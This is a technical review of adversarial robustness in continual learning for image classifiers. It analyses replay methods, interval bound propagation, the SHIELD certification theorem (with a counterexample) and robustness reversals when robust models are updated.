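In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained undefended networks on MNIST, two digits at a time, and measured the average length of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. This average, which they call an average local Lipschitz constant, grew over the stages. They attribute the growth to the finer boundaries a network needs as classes are added, which is very close to the explanation that new tasks make the output steeper.

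But the loss gradient also grows when a network forgets because, like the gradient penalty, it depends on the probability of the wrong class. With two classes, if forgetting a digit raises that probability from 1% to 90%, the loss gradient becomes 90 times as long even though the scores are no steeper. Measuring the gradients of the scores instead, on images that the network classifies correctly at every stage, would remove most of this effect. Kim and Lee also report growing curvature, but they measure it with respect to the last layer's weights, so it doesn't describe sensitivity to the input.

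A second argument that robustness declines is that adversarial examples made for the fourth-stage network fooled the fifth-stage network more often than the reverse. With the replay method iCaRL, the success rates were 94.1% and 84.3%. The later network may be more fragile, but the difference could also arise because it has two more classes that an altered digit can be mistaken for.

### Stored images and training on everything at once

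Cho and colleagues found that a buffer of 2,000 images, 4% of CIFAR-10's training set, helped every method they tested both with and without one. They adapted R-LUCIR, an existing replay method, to adversarial training.

| Method, 2,000 stored images | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Robust backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73% | 24.34% | 23.86% | −59.35 |
| R-LUCIR | 62.90% | 29.23% | 26.12% | −30.71 |
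| FLAIR | 63.81% | 30.28% | 27.65% | −12.08 |
| R-LUCIR with augmentation | 61.54% | 31.09% | 29.81% | −56.48 |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29% | 33.35% | 30.06% | −12.49 |

With augmentation, R-LUCIR and FLAIR+ ended with nearly the same accuracy, both on clean images and under AutoAttack, although their robust backward transfer differed by 44 points. On CIFAR-100 without augmentation, FLAIR reached 13.45% under AutoAttack, compared with 8.68% for the best of the other methods. Augmentation closed most of that gap too, with an adapted version of iCaRL reaching 13.61% and FLAIR+ reaching 14.43%.

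FLAIR is also vulnerable to attacks made using an earlier version of the network, without access to the current one. On CIFAR-100, Kim and Lee used a single gradient step to make adversarial examples for the ninth-stage network, then tested them on the final one. Nearly 50% succeeded against the defended networks they tested, which included FLAIR and FLAIR+.

Cho and colleagues don't include a network trained on all the classes at once, but Mi and colleagues trained one with the same architecture and tested it against attacks of the same size. Its accuracy under PGD was 50.93%, about 21 points higher than FLAIR's with 2,000 stored images. If FLAIR's network had the same ratio of robust to clean accuracy as Mi and colleagues' network, 0.64, it would have reached about 41% under PGD. By this calculation, about half of the gap comes from lower clean accuracy and half from attacks succeeding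 more often on images that FLAIR's network classifies correctly when clean. The split is approximate because the two groups used different training settings.

The jointly trained network recognises the same ten classes as FLAIR's, so the number of classes can't explain why FLAIR's network reaches only 30%. Learning the other eight classes may barely reduce robustness within each pair. The joint network had 74.63% accuracy under PGD when told which pair each image came from, and the plainly trained sequential network averaged 74.2% just after learning each pair, when it had probably forgotten all the others.

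That comparison may make the joint network look better than it is. In the task-incremental tests of Mi and colleagues, accuracy is often higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is usually stronger. For example, simple replay on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images reaches 24.04% under AutoAttack and 21.16% under PGD. This is probably because the attacks pushed some images towards classes outside the task, which the test then ruled out. Attacks restricted to the task's classes would probably succeed more often.

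Retraining on all the data avoids the problem when the old data are still available, but it is slow. In the supplementary materials to Mi and colleagues' paper, one pass of adversarial training took 1,787 seconds on all the data and 356 seconds with replay.

### Robustness lost with little forgetting

The clearest evidence of lost robustness comes from simple replay on CIFAR-10 with 5,120 stored images. When Mi and colleagues told the network which task each image belonged to, it lost 2.56 points of clean accuracy on earlier tasks and 19.34 points of accuracy under PGD. GEM showed a similar pattern on rotated digits, but here the attacks were of ordinary size and the network had proper adversarial training. If the attacks were indeed aimed at the wrong classes, the true loss is probably larger, because the final network has more classes outside the task than the early networks did.

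They attribute the problem to the small number of old images in the buffer. The network overfits these images, so the attacks it trains on point in different directions from those for a network trained on all classes at once. As evidence, they found that the two networks' gradients were more similar when the buffer was larger.

They call this gradient obfuscation, which usually means that a network's gradients mislead an attacker and make the network look more robust than it is. The evidence doesn't show that, because two networks can have different gradients that are each accurate for their own network. In the class-incremental setting, replacing PGD with AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients, lowered accuracy only from 27.28% to 26.69%. Overfitting to a small sample of old images is a simpler explanation.

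The method weakens the push on old classes during training by subtracting an amount from each class's score, with more subtracted for classes that have fewer training images. (It also uses a tuned constant, which this example omits.) In the second stage with a buffer of 200, each old class has about 100 images and each new one has 5,000, so the adjustment divides the odds of an old class against a new one by 50. Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a bird, a new class, a 60% probability of being a bird and a 40% probability of being an aeroplane, an old class. The adjustment lowers the aeroplane probability to about 1.3%, and the push on the aeroplane score shrinks accordingly. At test time the network uses its original scores.

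With 5,120 stored images, the full method reduced clean forgetting from 37.72 to 23.64 points in the class-incremental setting. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.69% to 30.49%. Accuracy under PGD rose to 31.31%, still almost 20 points below joint training. With 200 stored images, the method raised PGD accuracy by half a point on ResNet-18 but by 12 points on a vision transformer, from 18.05% to 30.42%.

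### Which old images to store

The method's other component selects images for the buffer. It counts how many of PGD's ten steps on a training image leave the image misclassified, and stores only images with a count below five. These images tend to lie far from the boundary between classes.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to combine adversarial training with replay, and it described the forgetting of robustness as a problem in its own right. Its method, TABA, focuses on images near the decision boundary. It blends one old and one new image, both misclassified under attack, in roughly equal parts and trains the network on the result with a mixed label. On CIFAR-10 split into five stages, with 2,000 stored images, the paper reported that TABA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.71% to 19.74%.

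Cho and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit. In their version, TABA with equal blending gave 18.45%, compared with 25.87% for the replay method it builds on. TABA did best, at 24.18%, when the old image's share was zero, which means no blending. No code was available, so they wrote their own implementation and may have missed something that matters.

Bai and colleagues also tried storing some boundary images, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 16.71% to 10.88%. This suggests it is better to store images that are hard to attack, but the direct evidence is weak. When Mi and colleagues added their selection rule to the score adjustment, accuracy under PGD rose from 18.58% to 19.81%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across three runs.

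### Related work from 2026

Two 2026 papers apply adversarial training to related problems. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues study networks that must learn from a few examples to resist new attacks, rather than to recognise new classes. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on six tasks, one after another, adding small adversarial changes to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

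With the adversarial changes, the language model forgot slightly less, 2.70 points instead of 3.42, whereas the image classifiers forgot more. One possible reason is that most of the language model's weights were frozen. Its average performance rose from 55.21 to 55.90, a small difference given that each task had only 200 test examples. When the model learned all six tasks together, the same training raised performance more, from 52.92 to 56.27, so most of the benefit probably doesn't depend on learning in stages.

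## Certified guarantees across a sequence of tasks

The experiments with DGP and FLAIR measured robustness with attacks, so they can't show whether the region where a network's answer provably stays the same shrinks as the network learns. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trained networks to have such regions while learning ten tasks in sequence. Networks trained with SHIELD kept most of their accuracy under small attacks. The paper also gives a theorem about when the proof for an old image still holds after the network learns a new task. As printed, the theorem is wrong because it overlooks the possibility that the network's output becomes more sensitive to changes in the image.

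### Interval bound propagation

SHIELD uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel value by a range and works out, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each unit can take. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the input ranges form a box of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the midpoints μ and half-widths r of its input ranges into

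midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range by zero. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the box can alter the answer.

For example, suppose an input has two pixels, both equal to 1, and ε = 0.1. The first layer has two units, u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Their midpoints are 2 and 0, and both half-widths are 0.2, so u lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and v lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After ReLU, v lies between 0 and 0.2. If the correct class's score is u − v, IBP puts it between 1.6 and 2.2. Another class with a fixed score of 1.5 can't score higher than the correct class anywhere in the box, so IBP certifies the answer.

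If the rival's score is 1.7, IBP fails to certify the answer, although the network is robust because the correct answer's score never falls below 1.8. IBP's bound of 1.6 combines the lowest u with the highest v, but u is at its lowest, 1.8, only when both pixels are 0.9, and then v is 0.

These errors build up with depth, as they do in the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that in networks without nonlinearities, IBP becomes exponentially looser with depth at the start of training. IBP multiplies the input radius by |W_D| · … · |W₁|, while the true range depends on |W_D · … · W₁|, where positive and negative effects can cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP is in effect a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm, and it is local because a ReLU unit that stays off throughout the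 box contributes nothing to the later ranges.

Training can make the bounds much tighter. SHIELD's interval loss uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, so the network learns to classify the whole box correctly. This usually lowers clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues explain the drop by showing how strict the conditions for exact bounds are. If two linear layers combine into a 100 × 100 matrix with exact bounds, the signs of at most 199 of its 10,000 entries can be chosen freely.

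### A separate network for each task

SHIELD trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task has its own embedding, a short list of learned numbers, which the hypernetwork turns into the weights of a separate classifier for that task. To limit forgetting, training penalises the squared change in the weights that the hypernetwork produces for earlier tasks.

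Each task's classifier has to fit only that task's images, so its minimum L from the law of robustness is the same after ten tasks as after one. New tasks can affect an old classifier only by making its weights drift.

This makes SHIELD a much easier test than one network learning everything, and with ten tasks the hypernetwork may not save memory. In one comparison on Permuted MNIST, *SHIELD* used a classifier with two layers of 50 units, or roughly 50,000 weights. The whole system had 2.8 million weights, because the hypernetwork's last layer needs about 50 weights to produce each classifier weight. Ten separate classifiers would have had only about 500,000 weights in total, and every certificate would have remained valid because later training would not have changed the old classifiers.

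Krukowski and colleagues also replaced the hypernetwork with a single network that used EWC, and kept the interval training. Clean accuracy fell from 97.96% to 58.77% on Permuted MNIST and from 67.45% to 15.97% on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the ten classes of a known task gives 10%. They don't report how accurate the EWC version was when it first learned each task, so its low accuracy may come from forgetting the old tasks or from never learning them well.

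The other new component, Interval MixUp, trains on blends of two images. If a blend is λ of one image and 1 − λ of the other, the box around it has radius |2λ − 1| · ε. The radius is 0.8ε when λ = 0.9 and zero when λ = 0.5, so the network doesn't have to be robust halfway between two images, where a decision boundary may have to pass. The loss is a weighted average of the losses for the two original labels. On CIFAR-100, Interval MixUp raised clean accuracy from 64.24% to 67.45% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.91% to 63.08%. On Rotated MNIST, it raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by the same amount.

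### The preservation theorem

Let the certified margin M be the lowest possible score of the correct class within the box minus the highest possible score of any other class there. Under the theorem, an old image x with a positive M keeps its certificate after an update to the weights if no score at x changes by as much as M/2.

A network with one input and two classes is enough to test this. Let the correct class's score be 1 + wx and the other class's score be 0, with x = 0, ε = 0.1 and w = 1. As the input varies from −0.1 to 0.1, the correct class's score varies from 0.9 to 1.1, so M = 0.9.

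Suppose a new task raises w from 1 to 20. The score at x = 0 is unchanged at 1, so the theorem's condition holds. But the score now ranges from −1 to 3 over the box, so the certificate no longer holds. The network is also actually easier to fool, because at an input of −0.1 the score is −1 and the wrong class wins.

This is the simplest case of the Lipschitz explanation. The margin at the old input stays at 1 and the network forgets nothing, but the slope grows by a factor of 20, so the distance to the nearest misclassified input shrinks from 1 to 0.05.

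The error is in one step of the proof in the supplement to *SHIELD*. The new scores at x do lie within the old ranges widened by the change at x, but it doesn't follow, as the proof requires, that the ends of the new ranges have moved by no more than that amount. The proof would work if the condition limited how far the ends of the ranges move.

To preserve robustness itself, whether or not IBP can still prove it, it's enough that no score changes by M/2 or more *anywhere in the box*. The largest such change is at most

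(change at x) + ε · K,

where K is the Lipschitz constant, in the ℓ∞ norm, of the difference between the new and old score functions. In the example, this is 0 + 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, far above M/2 = 0.45. The printed theorem leaves out the second term, just as GPM leaves the slopes unprotected.

The printed condition does guarantee that the network still classifies x itself correctly. The correct score leads by at least M before the update, and the lead can shrink by at most twice the change at x. The condition therefore rules out forgetting but not a loss of robustness.

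As their main evidence that certificates last, Krukowski and colleagues counted how many old images with a certificate met the condition after the final task. The averages were 97.70% on Permuted MNIST, 95.63% on Rotated MNIST and 99.00% on CIFAR-100. The condition shows only that these images remain correctly classified, although the paper describes them as remaining robustly classified.

SHIELD may still preserve most of its certificates, because its penalty keeps the old classifiers' weights from changing much, and small changes in the weights usually mean small changes in slope. Recomputing the certified margin of each old image with the final weights would check this directly, and it would take little compute because IBP needs only two passes through the network.

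### A version that covers the neighbourhood

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, proved a similar result that accounts for inputs near x. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p > 1/2 of the copies get that answer, the certified radius in the ℓ2 norm is σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

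After an update, the method estimates ζ, the share of noisy copies on which the old and new networks disagree. If p − ζ is above one half, the updated classifier has a certified radius of at least σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ).

With σ = 0.1, this handles the example with w = 20 correctly. The old network classifies nearly every noisy copy correctly, while the new one is wrong whenever the noise is below −0.05, which happens about 31% of the time. For the new network, the formula gives a radius of 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.69) ≈ 0.05, which is exactly the distance at which its answer changes.

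Ugare and colleagues tested the method on networks with some weights removed or stored less precisely. The average disagreement was at most about 1%. If p = 0.9, a 1% disagreement shrinks the certified radius by only about 4%. They didn't test networks that had learned a new task, where the disagreement on old images could be much larger.

### SHIELD under attack

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, SHIELD ended with 67.45% clean accuracy and 63.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.6% under attack for DGP. SHIELD's backward transfer for clean accuracy was −0.41, which must be in percentage points. A fraction of −0.41 would mean a loss of 41 points, which would put average clean accuracy when the tasks were new at an impossible 67.45 + 0.9 × 41 ≈ 104%.

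Krukowski and colleagues don't report backward transfer for accuracy under attack, but these figures limit how much accuracy SHIELD could have lost. Clean accuracy averaged 67.8% when SHIELD first learned the tasks, and accuracy under attack can't have been higher than that. Accuracy under attack ended at 63.08%, so the nine earlier tasks lost at most about 5 points each on average. At this attack size, SHIELD learned nine more tasks without losing much robustness.

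The comparison with DGP's clean accuracy is less certain. Krukowski and colleagues assume that Ru and colleagues accidentally swapped the CIFAR-100 columns for clean accuracy and FGSM, which would explain the odd FGSM figures. If so, DGP's clean accuracy would be 67.2% rather than 48.0%, about the same as SHIELD's and higher than GPM's instead of lower.

The 63.08% is also not verified accuracy, because a certificate at SHIELD's training radius does not cover perturbations as large as those AutoAttack could use. For CIFAR-100, SHIELD trained with boxes of radius 0.005, but AutoAttack could change each pixel by up to 2/255, or about 0.0078. On the digit tasks, the training radius was 0.01 and the AutoAttack limit was about 0.078, nearly eight times as large.

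The paper plots verified accuracy for each task, from a single training run, but doesn't give the values. Another plot shows verified accuracy against the size of the box, but only for Permuted MNIST after the final task.

Another experiment in *SHIELD* suggests that interval training isn't the main reason for the high accuracy under attack. It varied the weight of the interval loss relative to the ordinary loss on CIFAR-100. The first column of results is calculated from the final accuracy and backward transfer.

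| Weight of the interval loss | Clean, when first learned | Clean, at the end | AutoAttack, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 64.55% | 56.58% |
| Half | 68% | 67.45% | 63.08% |
| All | 65% | 64.93% | 61.24% |

Even with no interval loss, SHIELD had 56.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, 20 points more than DGP, so most of its advantage over DGP must come from something else, such as the separate classifiers, the different architecture or the blended images. The results on TinyImageNet, split into 40 tasks, support this. A hypernetwork without SHIELD's defences had 46.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.78% for SHIELD.

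The interval loss seems to have helped more with forgetting. Without it, clean accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8.39 points, compared with 0.41 points when it had half the weight, though these figures average only two runs. A plausible reason, based on the part of the theorem that does hold, is that a large certified margin lets the scores for an old image drift further before the answer changes. Adversarial training, by contrast, made forgetting worse when classes arrived in stages.

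### When the task is unknown

All these results are task-incremental. In the class-incremental test, SHIELD runs the image through every task's classifier and picks the one whose output has the lowest entropy, meaning the most confident prediction.

| Dataset | Clean, task known | Clean, task unknown | AutoAttack, task known | AutoAttack, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.96% | 97.46% | 80.08% | 79.76% |
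| Rotated MNIST | 98.32% | 42.32% | 82.91% | 36.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.45% | 23.11% | 63.08% | 15.17% |
| miniImageNet | 62.67% | 19.16% | 57.90% | 12.66% |

Permuted MNIST is an exception because each task scrambles the pixels differently, so an image probably looks like noise to every classifier except the one for its task. On CIFAR-100, most of the lost accuracy comes from picking the wrong classifier. If the correct classifier is right about 67% of the time, a final accuracy of 23% means SHIELD picks it for only about a third of the images.

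Attacks also do more damage when the task is unknown. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by about 4 points (from 67%) when the task is known and by about 8 points (from 23%) when it isn't.

SHIELD's certificates don't cover the choice of classifier. Suppose IBP proves that the first task's classifier labels every point in a box around an image as a cat. An attacker can still change the system's answer by finding a point in the box where the eighth task's classifier has higher confidence in a different label. Each new task adds another classifier that could be chosen by mistake, so robustness can decline even if the old classifiers' weights never change. A certificate for the whole system would also have to prove that the right classifier has the highest confidence throughout the box.

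### Following certificates through retraining

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) comes closest to tracking certificates from one task to the next. The experiments used classifiers, and "regression" in the title seems to have its software engineering meaning, where an update breaks something that used to work.

They trained a network on two classes of CIFAR-10, then retrained it four times, adding two classes each time. After the first stage, they chose 25 test images for which the verification tool DeepPoly had proved the network's answers robust to changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, about a thirtieth of the usual attack size. DeepPoly generally gives tighter bounds than IBP. After each retraining, they counted how many of the 25 certificates still held.

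| Classes learned | No old data | 20% of old data | Their method, with 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (88.7%) | 25 (88.7%) | 25 (88.7%) |
| 4 | 0 (38.9%) | 18 (67.9%) | 25 (57.4%) |
| 6 | 0 (26.9%) | 15 (48.6%) | 25 (45.7%) |
| 8 | 0 (22.3%) | 17 (46.1%) | 25 (38.6%) |
| 10 | 0 (17.4%) | 8 (45.8%) | 25 (33.8%) |

The percentages are clean accuracy over all the classes learned so far. Without old data, the network forgot the first two classes completely, so its certificates for those classes could no longer hold.

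In the middle column, the number of valid certificates dropped from 17 to 8 in the last stage, while clean accuracy barely changed. This could be a loss of robustness without much forgetting, but the network may also have forgotten some of what it learned about the first two classes without much change in overall accuracy. Pham and Sun don't report how many of the 25 images it still classified correctly. The two new classes also added possible wrong labels for each image, and the tool's bounds may have become looser.

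In the same experiment on MNIST, with a radius of 0.01 and 20% of the old data, the counts were 25, 22, 24, 24 and 25. Some certificates failed after one retraining and became valid again after a later one. The pattern doesn't look like a steady decline caused by a growing Lipschitz constant.

Their own method, certified continual learning, stores the range of every unit from the original proof and then protects the certificates in three steps:

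1. It adds ten random points from inside each certified box to the new training data, with the labels that the old network gave them.
2. It penalises the network when a training point from a certified box pushes a unit outside its stored range.
3. If a certificate still fails and the tool can't prove it again, the method adjusts the constants of the affected units until their ranges fit, loosening the stored ranges first if necessary.

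The check works on whole ranges, so it would catch the example with w = 20. The stored range for the correct score is 0.9 to 1.1, and the new one is −1 to 3.

The random points alone, without the other two steps, preserved all 25 certificates through every retraining on both datasets. But they protect only the chosen boxes. After the last MNIST retraining, the full method without old data still had all 25 certificates, yet it classified no test images of the digits 2 to 7 correctly. Its accuracy on the digits 0 and 1, which the certificates came from, was 64.4% and 78.1%.

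A network can therefore keep a small Lipschitz constant around a few chosen images while it forgets most of what it knew. Protecting all 25 also lowered final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 33.8% with 20% of the old data, although the drop on MNIST was only 0.6 points. Pham and Sun think the penalty on the weights probably caused the drop, so a different method might avoid it.

### Guarantees about other things

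Several other methods offer guarantees for continual learning, but not against changes to the input. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute a region of weights in which every network meets a requirement on an earlier task. If training on a new task would move the weights outside this region, their method returns them to a nearby point inside it. With several earlier tasks, the weights must stay where all the regions overlap. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) similarly gives each weight an allowed range, and each new task's ranges must lie inside the previous ones.

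In their experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a level of clean accuracy, which doesn't limit steepness. In the example with the score 1 + wx, every value of w classifies x = 0 correctly, so the safe region for w is unlimited. If they instead required a correct answer for every x between −0.1 and 0.1, w would have to stay between −10 and 10. If an update then set w to 20, the method would pull it back to just under 10. Their framework allows other requirements, so it could in principle use this one.

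"Certified" can also refer to accuracy on new data. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for computing an upper limit on a network's expected error after each task. This limit applies to ordinary inputs, not adversarial examples.

No published study appears to have tracked the certified radii of the same images from task to task. Pham and Sun's counts show only whether each radius is still at least 0.001 or 0.01, and SHIELD's plots show accuracy at chosen box sizes.

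IBP would make such a study fairly easy and could help separate forgetting from growing sensitivity. An image's certified margin is its ordinary margin minus an allowance for how much the scores might change within the box. A certificate can be lost because forgetting shrinks the ordinary margin or because steeper scores increase the allowance. In the example with w = 20, the ordinary margin stays at 1 and the allowance grows from 0.1 to 2. The allowance can also grow because the bounds become looser, so the study would also need to attack the same images.

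## Updating a model that is already robust

A deployed model can also be updated without learning new classes or tasks. Its owner might replace it with a more robust model or train it to resist a new kind of attack. These updates are meant to increase robustness, so if some is lost, the cause can't be later training that ignored robustness altogether. Adversarial training also continued throughout when classes arrived in stages, but an old image could then be mistaken for one of the new classes, which can't happen when the classes stay the same.

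### Losses that an average hides

In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues studied what happens when a better model replaces an older one. They count "robustness negative flips", inputs where an attack of a given size fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. They run the attack separately on each model, so the altered image that fools the new model may never have been tried on the old one.

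Suppose a company tests an old model and a new one on ten images. Attacks fail against the old model on images 1 to 6, and against the new model on images 1 to 4 and 7 to 9. Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but attacks now succeed on images 5 and 6, so the reversal rate is 20%. The overall increase doesn't show these two losses because the new model also resists attacks on three images where the old one failed.

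Angioni and colleagues compared seven published robust classifiers on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their attack, one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack, could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images stopped being robust. In the update where the most images lost robustness, robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, as about 144 images became robust and 126 stopped being robust. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, four successive upgrades raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 59.4%, and between 2.1% and 2.9% of the images stopped being robust in each upgrade.

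Ordinary forgetting can't explain these reversals, because the new models still classified nearly all the affected images correctly without alterations. The exceptions were at most about 0.03% of the test images on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet.

However, the old and new models were separate networks with different designs and training methods, so these reversals don't show that learning something new eroded robustness. Any two networks will differ on some borderline images. If the two models in the 6.3% case had failed independently, about 24% of the images would have reversed, so the models mostly fail on the same images. Comparing two training runs of the same model would show how much of the 6.3% is due to chance. Some reversals may be images on which the old model was never robust, but the attack failed to find a weakness.

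Reversals can happen even if the Lipschitz constant L falls. If L drops from 5 to 4 but the margin at an image drops from 2 to 1, the certified radius shrinks from 0.283 to 0.177. Angioni and colleagues measured neither quantity, so it's unclear whether the reversed images had smaller margins or steeper scores around them.

### Training to prevent reversals

Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the new model and fine-tunes it. For each training image, it searches within the attack limit for an altered image x′ that makes the following loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss:

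γ · H(x′) + α · ½‖f(x′) − f_new(x′)‖² + β · ½‖f(x′) − f_old(x′)‖².

Here f is the network in training and H is the usual classification loss, so the first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second term keeps the network's scores close to those of the new model it started from. The third keeps them close to the old model's scores, but only if the old model classifies x′ correctly. The three weights add up to 1, and γ was at most 0.1 in every setting tested, so the network mostly learns by imitating the two existing models.

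The condition on the third term is looser than the definition of a reversal because RCAT checks the old model only at x′, an altered image chosen to be hard for the network being trained. A different altered image might have fooled the old model, so RCAT also trains the network to match the old model around some images where the old model wasn't robust.

The table averages results over ten CIFAR-10 updates in which the new model was better on both clean and attacked images. Angioni and colleagues chose the ten with the highest reversal rates. PCT is an earlier method for preventing reversals on unaltered images, and PCAT adds adversarial training to it. Both methods start from the new model and train it to imitate only the old one.

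| Update method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 87.9% | 60.8% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 92.6% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| PCAT | 90.5% | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 89.6% | 60.5% | 4.7% |

PCT improves clean accuracy without using adversarial training. In one update, it raised clean accuracy from 87.11% to 94.65%, but robust accuracy fell from 59.35% to 15.95%. PCAT continued adversarial training and still lost 4.4 points of robust accuracy on average. This loss probably comes from imitating the less robust old model on every input. PCAT's fast single-step training attack is a less likely cause, because RCAT also used one and lost only 0.3 points.

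On CIFAR-10, RCAT barely reduced reversals and slightly lowered robust accuracy. The standard deviation of each individual reversal rate is about 0.5 points. On ImageNet, the average reversal rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9% and robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. RCAT also requires extra training, with 12 more passes over the CIFAR-10 data and two other networks running alongside the one being trained.

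Angioni and colleagues also applied RCAT to the four ImageNet upgrades in sequence, each time using the network from the previous step as the old model. The reversal rates were 1.96%, 1.58%, 1.66% and 2.02%, so they did not rise steadily. An image that resisted attack at the start but not at the end must have reversed in at least one upgrade, so this happened to at most 7.2% of the images, the sum of the four rates.

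As the number of training examples n grows, a model trained with a limit on reversals provably approaches the best model that satisfies the limit, at the usual rate of 1/√n. But that best model may be less accurate or less robust than the best model without the limit.

### Learning to resist a new kind of attack

A defender may also want to keep the same network and train it against each new attack. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD and then against FGSM. Its accuracy afterwards was 60.24% under FGSM but only 17.14% under PGD. The update had in effect replaced a strong defence with a weak one. Both attacks had the same size limit, so the network's true robust accuracy at that size was at most 17.14%.

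Their remedy, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), needs no stored images. It makes substitutes by adding noise to the new attack's images, cropping or rotating them, and blending pairs of them. It then trains the network to give the same outputs on these substitutes as before the update. With AIR, accuracy under PGD was 43.00%, about the same as the 42.56% from training on both attacks together.

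In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used attacks that differ more fundamentally. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, then StAdv, which warps an image by shifting its pixels slightly. They then added ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and finally ReColor, which changes an image's colours. The table shows accuracy after each stage when the network trained only on the newest attack.

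| Newest attack | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| StAdv | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| ℓ∞ | 87.99% | 70.53% | 11.17% | 41.63% | 63.46% |
| ReColor | 90.41% | 66.47% | 3.93% | 29.60% | 69.03% |

When the network learned to resist StAdv, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell by 24 points. Some of this was a general decline, since clean accuracy also fell by 10 points. When it next learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under StAdv fell by 43 points while clean accuracy rose by 7, so the network lost robustness to StAdv without forgetting the classes. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks recovered completely in the same update, presumably because resisting small ℓ∞ changes also helps against small ℓ2 ones.

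The same architecture can resist both StAdv and ReColor. When each update trained on whichever known attack did the most damage to each image, the final network had 57.53% accuracy under StAdv and 69.32% under ReColor. The attacks therefore don't conflict enough to explain the loss under StAdv. The updates that used a single attack were also adversarial training, but each protected the network only against that attack and similar ones.

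### Distances between clean and attacked scores

Dai and colleagues prove a theorem about the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. For an image x, let d₁ be the largest distance between the network's score vector at x and its score vector at any image that attack 1 can make from x. Define d₂ in the same way for attack 2. Then, with high probability,

loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · (average of d₁ + d₂) + sampling error.

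M is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the scores, which is √2 for the usual classification loss. The sampling error shrinks as more images are averaged. The proof compares both attacked images with the clean image. The first attack moves the scores by at most d₁ and the second by at most d₂, so the two attacked score vectors are at most d₁ + d₂ apart, and their losses differ by at most M(d₁ + d₂).

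If attack 1 is the old attack and attack 2 the new one, the theorem implies that a network with a low loss under the new attack and small distances also has a low loss under the old one. But it compares two attacks on one network, so it doesn't predict how much robustness an update will destroy, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. It also bounds the loss rather than the error rate, which can jump when the scores barely change.

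The bound can also be simplified by dropping d₂. The loss under the old attack exceeds the clean loss by at most M times the average of d₁, which measures how far the old attack can move the scores. As long as the new attack is allowed to leave an image unchanged, the loss under it is at least the clean loss. The loss under the old attack therefore exceeds the loss under the new attack by at most M times the average of d₁.

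The penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the average distance to the training loss. When an update uses only the newest attack, the penalty covers only d₂, so it can preserve robustness to the old attack only if keeping the scores steady under the new attack also keeps them steady under the old one.

For an ℓ2 attack, this is close to penalizing the local Lipschitz constant, because the scores can move by at most that constant times the attack size. By the same reasoning that gives the certified radius, the answer cannot change if every allowed attack moves the scores a distance of less than m/√2, where m is the margin.

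The penalty is less strict than a Lipschitz limit because it doesn't depend on how abruptly the scores change. If they jump by 1 when the input moves by 0.01 and then stay flat, the local Lipschitz constant is at least 100, but the distance between the scores is only 1. The penalty also works for warps and colour shifts, which have no natural ℓ2 size. However, training estimates the largest distance between scores with a single gradient step, which may miss it, so a small penalty doesn't certify robustness.

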